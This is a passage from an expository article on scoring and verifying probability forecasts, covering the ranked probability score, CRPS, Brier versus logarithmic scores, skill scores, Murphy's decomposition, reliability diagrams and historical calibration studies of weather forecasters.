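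The ranked probability score, which Edward Epstein published in 1969, takes account of this. In its usual modern form, the checker adds up the probabilities from the lowest category up and compares these running totals with what happened. Forecaster A gave a 10 percent chance of a cold day and a 60 percent chance of a day that was cold or normal. The day was neither, so A's score is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37. Forecaster B's is 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61. Some authors divide the score by the number of boundaries between categories, here two, to keep it between 0 and 1.

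Each of these squares is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as "Will it be cold?" or "Will it be cold or normal?", so the forecaster does best by answering all of them honestly. Wilks explains in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that Epstein instead derived the score from the losses of people who have to choose among several precautions. This derivation also guarantees strict propriety.

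Temperature has no natural categories, but a checker can ask the same kind of question at every point on the thermometer. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score for "Will the temperature be at or below this value?", added up over all possible values. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation for a software package, gives the formula

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

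where F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature at or below z, y is the observed temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three runs of a weather model predict 18, 20 and 22 degrees, the forecaster treats them as equally likely, and the temperature turns out to be 21. For thresholds between 18 and 20 degrees, the forecast probability that the temperature is at or below the threshold is one third. It should have been 0, so this range contributes 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 to the score. Between 20 and 21, the probability is two thirds and should have been 0, which contributes 0.44. Between 21 and 22, it is two thirds and should have been 1, which contributes 0.11. The exact total is 7/9, or about 0.78 degrees.

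If the forecaster had said only "20 degrees", his CRPS would have been 1 degree, the same as the absolute error. The score therefore measures probability forecasts and single-number forecasts on the same scale, which is one reason developers of recent weather models have trained with it. Absolute error is harmless here because it measures the distance between two temperatures, rather than between a probability and a yes-or-no outcome.

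### What a proper score cannot guarantee

An honest forecaster may still know nothing about the weather. Someone who sincerely believes that the chance of rain is 50 percent every day will score 0.25 every day. Winkler and Murphy (1968) proposed two standards for a good probability forecaster. Broadly, the normative standard is about whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent and express what he believes, and the substantive standard is about how well they correspond to the weather. A strictly proper rule gives him a reason to be honest, and it also gives better average scores to honest forecasters who know more. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, still stress that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality.

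Reporting honest probabilities can also stop being the forecaster's best choice if he cares about something other than his average score. Murphy and Winkler examined this problem in 1970. The proof of propriety assumes that his reward is linear in the score, so that an improvement of 0.1 is worth the same to him wherever it occurs. Many real rewards are not linear. Wilks gives the example of a person who would rather have $1,000 for certain than toss a coin for $2,000.

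Suppose an office pays a bonus for every forecast with a Brier score below 0.05. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent and says so will score 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't, so he never gets the bonus. If he says 0 percent instead, he gets the bonus whenever it stays dry, which he thinks has a 70 percent chance of happening. A prize for the best forecaster of the month also discourages honesty, because a cautious, honest record rarely comes first among many forecasters.

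Fear of a bad score has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster dreads large errors, and his displeasure grows with the square of his Brier score. He then wants to minimise p(1 − f)⁴ + (1 − p)f⁴. If he believes p is 30 percent, his best forecast f is 43 percent, because moving towards 50 percent reduces his largest possible error. An employer who wants honest probabilities should therefore pay in proportion to the score, and even that works only if the sums are small enough for the forecaster not to worry about the risk.

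### Brier or logarithmic?

Strict propriety does not settle which rule to use, because strictly proper rules all rank the true probability first but can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is worse. In *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, Stephen Jewson, who worked for a catastrophe-modeling company, gives the example of an event whose true chance is 4 percent, for which one forecaster says 10 percent and another says 0.

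| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0400 | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.0393 | 0.280 bits |
| 4% (true) | 0.0384 | 0.242 bits |
| 10% | 0.0420 | 0.279 bits |

If the true probability of an event is 4 percent, a forecast of 0 percent gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 10 percent, because it is 4 points from the truth instead of 6. Jewson considers this plainly wrong. In *The problem with the Brier score*, he argues that a forecast of zero is a disaster when the event happens fairly often, while a forecast that is somewhat too high is only inexact. People judge small probabilities by their ratios, and by ratio 0 percent is infinitely far from 4 percent. He adds that statisticians have long compared models by their likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data, and that the logarithmic score is the logarithm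 of that likelihood. He concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

His example depends heavily on the second forecaster saying 0 percent. If that forecaster had said 1 percent, the logarithmic scores would have been almost identical, since 1 percent is too low by a factor of 4 and 10 percent is too high by a factor of 2.5. Jewson also overstates his case when he says of a similar example that the likelihood favours the non-zero forecast in every sample, which is true only if the event happens at least once. An event with a 4 percent chance on each occasion has a 36 percent chance of never happening in 25 independent forecasts, and the forecaster who said 0 percent would then have a perfect logarithmic score.

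The two rules can also disagree when neither model gives a probability of zero. In an example from Roulston and Smith, the true chance of an event is 25 percent, model A gives 5 percent and model B gives 47.5 percent. Model A has the lower (better) expected Brier score, 0.228 against 0.238, but model B has the lower (better) expected logarithmic score, 0.97 bits against 1.14. A gambler who used model B against a bookmaker who used model A could expect his money to grow by about 12.5 percent per bet in the long run. The better model is less obvious here than in Jewson's example, because model B gives nearly even odds to an event that happens one time in four.

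The Brier score is symmetric, in that stating f when you believe p adds (f − p)² to your expected penalty, the same as stating p when you believe f. Savage showed that, for yes-or-no events, no other proper rule has this property, apart from changes of scale. The Brier score therefore suits people who think that an error of four percentage points matters equally at 4 percent and at 50 percent. Jewson objects that the same error matters differently at those two probabilities.

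Which of two wrong forecasts does more harm depends on how people use them. Suppose each user takes a precaution when the forecast exceeds a personal threshold. If the true chance is 4 percent, a forecast of 0 misleads users with thresholds below 4 percent, and a forecast of 10 percent misleads users with thresholds between 4 and 10 percent. The Brier score in effect weights all thresholds equally, so it penalizes the 10 percent forecast more. Roulston and Smith, and also Loveday and colleagues, explain that the logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100 percent.

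People have a threshold near zero when they face a terrible loss that they can easily prevent, like those Nichols had in mind in 1890 when he argued for tornado warnings at low probabilities. The logarithmic score therefore seems the better choice for rare and dangerous events, provided that forecasters never state zero. But one careless zero can outweigh years of good forecasts, and the score cannot rank two forecasting systems that have each made that mistake once, even if one is otherwise much better. Bröcker and Smith accept that evaluating such forecasts requires another score. For everyday rain forecasts, where few people's lives depend on the difference between 0 and 2 percent, the Brier score's tolerance of such errors is an advantage.

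### How skill scores can spoil propriety

A raw Brier score is hard to compare between places. In a desert town where it rains on 5 percent of days, a forecaster who always says 5 percent scores 0.0475. In a town where it rains on half the days, someone who always gives the base rate scores 0.25. Neither has any skill. Meteorologists therefore often report a skill score,

skill = 1 − B / B_ref

where B is the forecaster's average Brier score and B_ref is the score of a reference forecast, usually the base rate. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and the reference has a skill of 0. The 21 percent advantage that Diemer reported for the western offices in 1966 is a skill score of this kind.

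This rescaling can change which forecast earns the best expected score, because B_ref can depend on the weather. Suppose the base rate of rain is 20 percent, and the checker scores the base-rate forecast on the same occasions as the forecaster's own. The base-rate forecast scores 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a wet one. If the checker calculates skill separately for each forecast, the forecaster's squared error counts sixteen times as heavily on a dry day as on a wet one. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent then gets the best expected skill score by forecasting about 3 percent.

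The problem shrinks if the checker averages B and B_ref over many forecasts before dividing. If the forecaster believes 30 percent on every occasion and the occasions are independent, his best forecast is about 22 percent with ten forecasts and 29 percent with a hundred. With a hundred, B_ref hardly varies, so dividing by it barely distorts the incentive. Murphy showed in 1973 that both kinds of skill score are improper, but that the version that averages first is nearly strictly proper for collections of 100 or more forecasts.

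Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, describe a version that avoids this problem. The checker takes the base rate c from other years and sets B_ref to its long-run value, c(1 − c). B_ref is then a constant, so the skill score is proper, like the Brier score. In practice, checkers usually take the base rate from the same sample as the forecasts, which makes the skill score improper except in very large samples.

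Some meteorologists also wanted a score to be equitable, meaning that all forecasters without skill should get the same expected score, whatever constant probability they give. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no strictly proper score that averages over individual forecasts is equitable. If it rains on 20 percent of days, a strictly proper score must give a better long-run result to someone who always says 20 percent than to someone who always says 50 percent, even though neither can tell wet days from dry ones. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more fundamental than equitability. They suggest that one could avoid the conflict by no longer talking about "skill" and comparing the scores of different forecasting systems instead.

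## Calibration, resolution and the reliability diagram

A Brier score is a single number, so it does not show why one forecaster did better than another. A forecaster can score badly because his percentages do not match how often it rains, because he cannot tell wet days from dry ones, or because the weather where he works is hard to predict. Meteorologists separate these causes by grouping forecasts of the same probability and comparing each group with the weather that followed. Frederick Sanders, a meteorologist at MIT, published a way to do this in 1963. In 1973, Murphy published the version that became standard.

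### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose group k contains nₖ of a forecaster's N forecasts, all with the same probability fₖ, and rain followed a share oₖ of them. The algebra behind a forecaster's expected score applies here too, with the observed frequency oₖ in place of his belief p, so the average Brier score within the group is

oₖ(1 − fₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)fₖ² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

Averaging over all the forecasts gives Sanders's partition:

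B = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

The first sum is the calibration term, which is zero if rain follows each forecast as often as the forecaster said it would. The second is the variance left within the groups, which is zero only if every group is entirely wet or entirely dry. Even an excellent forecaster rarely gets the second term close to zero. If rain follows 30 percent of the 30 percent forecasts, that group is perfectly calibrated, but the variance within it is still 0.21.

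Sanders's second term therefore depends partly on how variable the weather is, and Murphy separated that part out. Write ō for the base rate. The group frequencies average to ō, and their squares average to ō² plus the variance of the frequencies, so

(1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

Substituting this into Sanders's partition gives Murphy's:

B = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

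or, in words, the calibration term minus resolution plus uncertainty. Resolution is large when rain is much more frequent after some forecasts than after others. It has a minus sign because lower Brier scores are better. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always gives the base rate, and the forecaster has no influence on it.

When base rates differ, raw Brier scores can rank two forecasters in the wrong order. The psychologist Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, imagines two doctors who estimate the probability that each of their patients has a disease. Doctor A scores 0.13 with patients of whom 10 percent have it, and doctor B scores 0.23 with patients of whom 45 percent do. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.09 for A's patients and 0.2475 for B's, so A did worse than the base rate and B did slightly better, even though A has the better raw score.

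Sanders and Murphy used the word "resolution" with opposite meanings. Sanders meant the variance left within the groups, which a good forecaster makes small, while Murphy meant the differences between the groups, which a good forecaster makes large. If resolution rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the forecasts got worse by Sanders's definition and better by Murphy's. Yates therefore writes "Sanders resolution" and "Murphy resolution". The two always add up to the uncertainty, so if two forecasters are scored on the same days, both measures rank the same one as better at sorting those days.

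Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one that also makes the terms easier to interpret. Siegert replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain in its group and recalculates the Brier score. The improvement is the calibration term. The difference between this new score and the score from always forecasting the base rate is the resolution.

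### The Philadelphia trial

Stallard's Philadelphia trial ran from February 1963 to January 1965. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty gave a probability of rain for each of the coming twelve-hour periods, and the reading from the airport gauge determined whether a period counted as rainy. The forecasters mostly used steps of 10 percent, with finer steps for very low probabilities.

Stallard merged forecasts above 90 percent into one group and those below 10 percent into another, and used the average forecast for each group. He divided forecasts of 15 and 25 percent equally between the neighbouring groups, so some counts end in a half. This table covers 12 to 24 hours after map time, the time of the weather map the forecaster worked from.

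| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Followed by rain | Share followed by rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 98% | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| About 2% | 781 | 22 | 3% |
| Total | 1,462 | 262 | 18% |

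Take the 90 percent group as an example. Its 41 forecasts were about 7 points too high, so the group adds 41 × 0.071² / 1,462, or 0.00014, to the calibration term. Its frequency of rain was 65 points above the base rate, so it adds 41 × 0.65² / 1,462, or 0.012, to the resolution. Adding up all the groups gives

0.0004 − 0.0576 + 0.1471 = 0.0899

The calibration term is tiny. Correcting every percentage afterwards to match the observed frequencies would have improved the Philadelphia forecasters' Brier score only from 0.0899 to 0.0895. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution, so the forecasters would have needed to know more about the weather to improve their score much further.

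Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that other strictly proper scores split in the same way for forecasts with any finite number of categories. With the logarithmic score, the Philadelphia table gives a calibration term of 0.004 bits, a resolution of 0.247 bits and an uncertainty of 0.678 bits.

The partition also shows how the forecasts got worse at longer lead times. The last two columns give the improvement over always forecasting the long-run base rate of 22.5 percent.

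| Hours after map time | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Gain over base rate | Gain as Stallard printed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–24 | 0.0004 | 0.058 | 0.147 | 0.090 | 40% | 41% |
| 24–36 | 0.0014 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.113 | 24% | 33% |
| 36–48 | 0.0037 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 11% | 5% |

The two columns differ because Stallard calculated a percentage gain for each group from rounded scores and then averaged the gains. At 36 to 48 hours, the 90 percent group contained a single forecast, and the day stayed dry. He calculated its gain as −1,925 percent, which alone lowered the average for all 731 forecasts by 2.6 percentage points. The other column avoids this problem by comparing the Brier scores directly.

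By either calculation, the forecasts lost most of their advantage by the second day, and nearly all of the loss was in resolution. Calibration remained fair, and for forecasts of 40 percent or less, the observed frequencies were still within 7 percentage points of the stated probabilities. The forecasters evidently recognized that they knew less about the second day, and gave fewer high probabilities.

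Stallard used Sanders's definition and concluded that resolution is "inherently poor" when forecasts are checked against only one gauge. For five months he also checked them against ten stations between Baltimore and Newark. The gain over the base rate rose from 40 to 55 percent, and the penalty for lack of resolution fell from 59 to 43 percent of the base rate's score, although the forecasts were the same. One gauge is either wet or dry, while the share of ten stations with rain can be 0.3, so it can come much closer to a 30 percent forecast. Stallard also changed what counted as rain, so the added stations may not account for all of the improvement. Sanders's definition has the drawback that a forecaster's "resolution" can improve without any change in his forecasts.

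### Drawing and reading the diagram

A reliability diagram of the Philadelphia table has forecast probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100 percent. Each group of forecasts is one point, so the 20 percent group is at 20 across and 19 up, the 60 percent group at 60 across and 61 up, and the 90 percent group at 90 across and 83 up. The diagram also has a diagonal line, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would lie, and a horizontal line at the base rate, 18 percent. A line joins the points, and the number of forecasts in each group appears beside its point or in a bar chart underneath.

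The points for 12 to 24 hours stay close to the diagonal up to 80 percent and fall a little below it at higher probabilities.

The diagram shows two of Murphy's terms. The calibration term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and the resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the horizontal line. Both averages weight each point by its number of forecasts. Siegert notes that this geometry is specific to the Brier score.

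A group of forecasts improves on the base rate if its point is closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line. Some reliability diagrams therefore include a "no-skill" line halfway between the two, as in DKRZ's *RelDiag*, the documentation for a climate-forecasting tool. The Philadelphia forecasters gave a 50 percent chance of rain 16 times at 36 to 48 hours, and it rained 5 of those times (31 percent). The no-skill line is at 34 percent for a forecast of 50 percent, so they would have scored slightly better on those 16 occasions by giving the base rate.

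An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0 and 100 percent. Rain follows his low forecasts too often and his high forecasts too rarely, so his points form a line flatter than the diagonal. The Philadelphia forecasts for 36 to 48 hours show this pattern somewhat. Rain followed 16 percent of the 10 percent forecasts, but only 44 percent of the 50 and 60 percent forecasts combined.

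An underconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to the base rate, so the line on the reliability diagram is steeper than the diagonal. Hallenbeck's forecasts from 1920 tend to be underconfident at the higher probabilities.

If a forecaster is biased in one direction, all or most of the points lie on the same side of the diagonal. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, gives an example from two forecasters who predicted ice forming on aircraft in flight. In their forecasts for one to eight hours ahead, the average probability was 46 percent, but icing occurred only 35 percent of the time. When they said 50 percent, it occurred about 25 percent of the time. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead had almost no overall bias, and the points lay closer to the diagonal. The short-term forecasts still had the higher skill score, 0.24 against 0.17, because they had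 better resolution.

The diagram has to show the number of forecasts in each group because readers would otherwise give every point the same weight. More than half of the Philadelphia forecasts are in the lowest group, and only 4 percent are in the two highest. If one more of the 18 forecasts in the highest group had preceded a dry period, that group's point would have fallen by almost 6 percentage points. One more rainy period in the lowest group would have raised its point by about 0.1 percentage points. The counts also show how often the forecaster gives high or low probabilities. A forecaster who says 40 percent nearly every day and one who mostly says 5 or 90 percent can both have points on the diagonal, but the second is far more useful.

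### Is the 90 percent group really off the diagonal?

Rain followed 34 of the 41 forecasts of 90 percent, or 83 percent of them. If the true chance had been 90 percent each time, the expected count would have been 36.9. If the occasions are independent, the standard deviation of the count is √(41 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 1.9, so the actual count was 1.5 standard deviations below the expected one. An exact calculation gives an 11 percent chance of 34 or fewer, and an 18 percent chance of a count at least this far from 36.9 in either direction. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have produced this gap of 7 points, even though it looks bad on the diagram.

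Combining the top two groups gives slightly stronger evidence of overconfidence. Rain followed 50 of their 59 forecasts, compared with an expected 54.5, and the chance of 50 or fewer is about 3 percent. The forecasters may have been slightly overconfident when they were nearly certain of rain. But combining groups after seeing which ones had less rain than forecast makes a small probability easier to find. Wet periods also tend to follow one another, so these 59 forecasts provide less evidence than 59 independent ones would.

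A small gap can be as surprising as a large one if the group is big enough. If the average forecast in the lowest group was exactly 2 percent, rain was expected after 15.6 of its 781 forecasts, and it fell after 22. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the count is 1.6 standard deviations above the expected number.

The calibration term needs the same caution, because chance moves points off the diagonal even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. For such a forecaster, each group adds fₖ(1 − fₖ)/N to the term on average, whatever the size of the group. For the Philadelphia forecasts at 12 to 24 hours, these additions total about 0.0012, three times the actual calibration term. In all eight groups from 10 to 80 percent, the number of times it rained was within half a standard deviation of the expected number, which should happen by chance less than once in a thousand such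 tables. The forecasters may have been very lucky, or they may have kept a tally and adjusted their forecasts as they went along.

At 36 to 48 hours, with half as many forecasts, chance alone would produce a calibration term of about 0.0023. The actual term was 0.0037, so chance could account for more than half of the apparent miscalibration.

### How the choice of groups changes the picture

Forecasters who use round percentages group their forecasts as they make them. A computer may give 31.7 percent one day and 32.4 percent the next, so someone has to decide how to group its forecasts.

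If every forecast is different and none are merged, each group contains one forecast and its frequency of rain is either 0 or 100 percent. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the partition is then useless, because the calibration term equals the whole Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty, whether the forecasts are good or bad.

Very large groups hide miscalibration. If we divide the Philadelphia forecasts for 12 to 24 hours into only two groups, below 50 percent and 50 percent or higher, and use the average forecast in each, the calibration term falls from 0.0004 to less than 0.0001, because forecasts that are too high cancel out others that are too low. The resolution falls from 0.058 to 0.047, because 60 percent and 90 percent forecasts are now in the same group. The three terms add up to 0.100, although the Brier score is 0.090.

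Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, explain the discrepancy. Murphy's partition is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are the same. Otherwise it needs two more terms, one for how much the forecasts vary within each group and one for how far that variation follows the weather:

B = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty + within-group variance − within-group covariance

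The covariance term includes a factor of two. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With very few groups, the usual three terms added up to as much as 25 percent more than the Brier score. They recommend including the two extra terms in the resolution, which then depends much less on the number of groups. Siegert would instead include them in the calibration term. The choice doesn't affect the Brier score, but two people who choose differently can report different calibration terms for the same forecasts.

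The choice of groups can change the diagram even more than the numbers. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 groups of equal width. The three diagrams look as if they came from different forecasting systems, and only the one with 10 groups has a sharp upward spike. Using groups with equal numbers of forecasts does not reliably solve the problem, because many forecasts can share the value at the boundary between two groups. An analyst could also try several groupings and publish the one that makes the forecasts look best.

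### Consistency bars

Bröcker and Smith (2006) proposed consistency bars, which show how far from the diagonal a point could fall by chance. The bars come from simulating the weather many times on the assumption that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a 90 percent chance of rain after each 90 percent forecast, and so on. The frequency of rain in each group of forecasts varies slightly between simulations, and the group's bar covers most of the simulated frequencies, such as the middle 95 percent.

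For the 41 Philadelphia forecasts of 90 percent, the bar would run from about 80 to 98 percent, which includes the observed 83 percent. For the 23 forecasts of 50 percent, it would run from about 30 to 70 percent. The observed 52 percent is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, because so few forecasts could reveal little except severe miscalibration.

Consistency bars work with any grouping, but they do not show which grouping to use. In their simplest form they also treat the occasions as independent. In weather forecasting they often are not, since one storm can spoil several forecasts in a row, and the bars are then too short. To account for this in their diagrams, Loveday and colleagues resample blocks of consecutive forecasts rather than single ones, so that most storms fall within one block.

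*Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) derives confidence intervals for how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the true ones on average. The derivation uses groups within which the true probability is the same, a condition that real groups in a reliability diagram rarely meet. The paper proves that the intervals are still valid when the condition fails, but tend to be wider than necessary.

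### Letting the data choose the groups

Dimitriadis and colleagues developed a method that removes the need to choose groups. It assumes only that rain does not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. Under that assumption, it finds the curve that best fits the outcomes without ever falling, a technique called isotonic regression. They named the method CORP, for "consistent", "optimally binned", "reproducible" and "pool-adjacent-violators". The last is the algorithm that finds the curve.

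The algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and finds neighbouring values where the higher forecast has the lower frequency of rain. It merges them, calculates their combined frequency of rain, and repeats until no such pairs are left. The higher Philadelphia forecasts for 36 to 48 hours show how it works.

| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Followed by rain | Share followed by rain | Share after merging |
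|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46 | 15.5 | 34% | 33% |
| 40% | 30 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 16 | 5 | 31% | 33% |
| 60% | 27 | 14 | 52% | 52% |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 69% |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 69% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 69% |

Rain followed both of the 80 percent forecasts but not the one 90 percent forecast, so the algorithm merges these two groups, giving rain on 2 of 3 occasions, or 67 percent. The next group down has a higher frequency, 70 percent, so the algorithm merges it too, giving 9 of 13, or 69 percent. The observed frequencies for the 30, 40 and 50 percent forecasts also fall slightly where they should rise, so the algorithm merges them into one group at 33 percent. Each merged group appears as a horizontal stretch on the diagram.

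The result fits Stallard's conclusion from the same forecasts in the 1960s. He thought that beyond 36 hours the average forecaster could not distinguish probabilities between 40 and 100 percent to within 10 points, and he recommended steps of 20 percent for the public forecasts.

Merging lowers the calibration term for these forecasts from 0.0037 to 0.0028 and the resolution from 0.018 to 0.017. Most of the change comes from the single 90 percent forecast, which had accounted for nearly a third of the calibration term. At 12 to 24 hours, the observed frequencies already rise at every step, so there is nothing to merge. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that their terms equal Murphy's if the observed frequencies never fall as the forecast probability rises.

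Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan call the terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty and, like Siegert, define them as differences between scores. With isotonic regression, the first two are never negative, and miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty equals the mean score exactly under any proper scoring rule. In simulations, the CORP curve was closer to the true curve than curves made by sorting forecasts into fixed groups in nearly every case, except when the true curve was almost flat and a few large groups did slightly better.

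At Niamey, the terms separate problems that the Brier score combines. Forecasting the base rate scored 0.244. The raw ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one of the best in the world, did worse, at 0.266, because its miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed its discrimination of 0.044. Statistical correction reduced the miscalibration to 0.018 but also reduced the discrimination to 0.030. A purely statistical forecast had the best score, 0.206, with a miscalibration of 0.017 and a discrimination of 0.056.

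CORP diagrams also need to show how much the curve could vary by chance. Consistency bands, drawn around the diagonal, show how much a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would vary, and confidence bands, drawn around the curve, show where the true curve probably lies. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper on the method, uses consistency bands by default because readers usually want to know whether chance alone could explain the curve's distance from the diagonal.

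The method overstates both miscalibration and discrimination in small samples. It measures both from the score of the corrected forecasts, which look better than they would on new data because the curve is fitted to the same outcomes used to judge it. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which applies CORP to machine learning, warns that the fit can be optimistic and uses it only as a description, alongside the ordinary Brier score on separate data. With 92 forecasts at Niamey, the difference between miscalibrations of 0.017 and 0.018 is too small to be meaningful.

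Researchers have since extended the method beyond yes-or-no events. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, adapted it to forecasts of averages and quantiles, such as the temperature that a forecaster expects one night in ten to stay below. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) shows that a standard likelihood-ratio test for calibration is built from the curve's deviations from the diagonal. Bröcker (2020), in *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, also avoids grouping, but by testing the accumulated differences between forecasts and outcomes.

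Even a stable diagram does not always show which forecasts are better. Loveday and colleagues used CORP diagrams to compare an automated weather forecast with the official one, but they needed a proper score to tell which performed better overall.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a more striking case in machine learning. Other researchers had recommended correcting image classifiers' probabilities by histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its group. They had judged the results only by calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Resin recalculated the results with Murphy's three terms for seven classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories. Histogram binning lowered the average calibration term from 0.00063 to 0.00009. But it also lowered the resolution from 0.083 to 0.072, so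 the Brier score more than doubled, from 0.008 to 0.018, and accuracy fell from 95 to 89 percent. A smoothed version of isotonic regression improved calibration without reducing resolution, and gave the best Brier score of all the methods he compared.

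## How well weather forecasters judged probabilities

From April 1967 to March 1968, the Weather Bureau checked its forecasters' rain probabilities at stations nationwide. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research on how well people judge probabilities, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) plotted about a quarter of the results, with more than 16,800 forecasts for each of three successive periods. The observed frequency of rain differed from the stated probability by an average of 3 percentage points in the first period and 5 in the third. As in Philadelphia, the forecasters gave fewer high probabilities for the later periods.

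Earlier results were more mixed. In the Salt Lake City trial, eight forecasters made 1,095 rain forecasts in steps of 20 percentage points, and their probabilities were too high over most of the range. The 4,138 rain forecasts that Root analysed were overconfident at both ends of the probability scale. Murphy told the reviewers that forecasters had since gained years of experience with probabilities. He added that the 1967–68 forecasts came from everyday work, while some of the earlier forecasts came from experiments or concerned events that forecasters did not usually put probabilities on.

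Some apparent miscalibration also comes from the definition of rain. Winkler and Murphy checked 3,174 six-hour and 2,936 twelve-hour forecasts from Hartford without knowing whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace (less than 0.01 inch) as rain. The six-hour probabilities were very well calibrated if traces counted but too high if they did not, while the twelve-hour probabilities were too low if traces counted and very well calibrated otherwise.

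Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine and experimental forecasts that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. The forecasts also had skill. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, cite the 1977 study for an average skill score of about 31 percent across all lead times in a sample of National Weather Service rain forecasts.

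### Temperature ranges in Denver

A forecaster can express uncertainty about rain with a single probability, but temperature can take many values. From August 1972 to March 1973, Murphy and Winkler had four experienced forecasters in Denver assign probabilities to ranges of temperature. Each forecaster predicted one maximum and one minimum on each of 30 to 34 occasions, for a total of 254 forecasts.

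All four forecasters began with the median, the temperature they thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below. Two of them then split each half into two equally likely parts, and split the outer parts again in the same way. This gave them one range with a 50 percent chance of containing the temperature and another with a 75 percent chance. The other two forecasters took ranges of 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit around the median and judged the probability of each.

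| Method | Forecasts | Width of range | Probability of range | Temperature inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability fixed, width judged | 132 | 6.2°F on average | 50% | 45% |
| Probability fixed, width judged | 132 | 11.7°F on average | 75% | 73% |
| Width fixed, probability judged | 122 | 5°F | 60% on average | 46% |
| Width fixed, probability judged | 122 | 9°F | 80% on average | 66% |

The forecasters who judged widths were very well calibrated. Their 50 percent ranges contained the temperature 60 times, compared with an expected 66, a gap that chance alone often produces. The forecasters who judged probabilities were overconfident. Their 5-degree ranges contained the temperature 56 times instead of about 73, which is more than three standard deviations too few if the forecasts are independent. But they did recognize which forecasts were safe, as they were right 16 of the 17 times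 they gave a 5-degree range a probability of 80 percent or more.

Both pairs of forecasters seem to have known the weather about equally well, since one pair's 5-degree ranges contained the temperature about as often as the other pair's slightly wider 50 percent ranges. They differed in how they expressed that knowledge. Perhaps it is easier to find a range with even odds than to estimate the odds for a given range. But only two forecasters used each method, so the difference could also be between the people.

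In a later experiment by Murphy and Winkler, forecasters who judged widths produced 432 sets of ranges. The 50 percent ranges contained the temperature 54 percent of the time, and the 75 percent ranges 79 percent of the time, so if anything they were too wide. However, Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that in two laboratory studies, people were instead better calibrated when they judged probabilities for given values. The Denver method may therefore not work as well for other people or other questions.

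### Before and after seeing the computer's forecast

By 1972, forecasters also received rain probabilities that a computer had calculated from a numerical weather model and past statistics. From December 1972 to March 1973, Murphy and Winkler tested how forecasters used them. Nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, covered five towns, and six in Seattle covered two. Each wrote down a probability after studying everything except the computed forecast, then looked at that forecast and gave a final probability. The forecasters gave 7,188 probabilities in total, counting both rounds.

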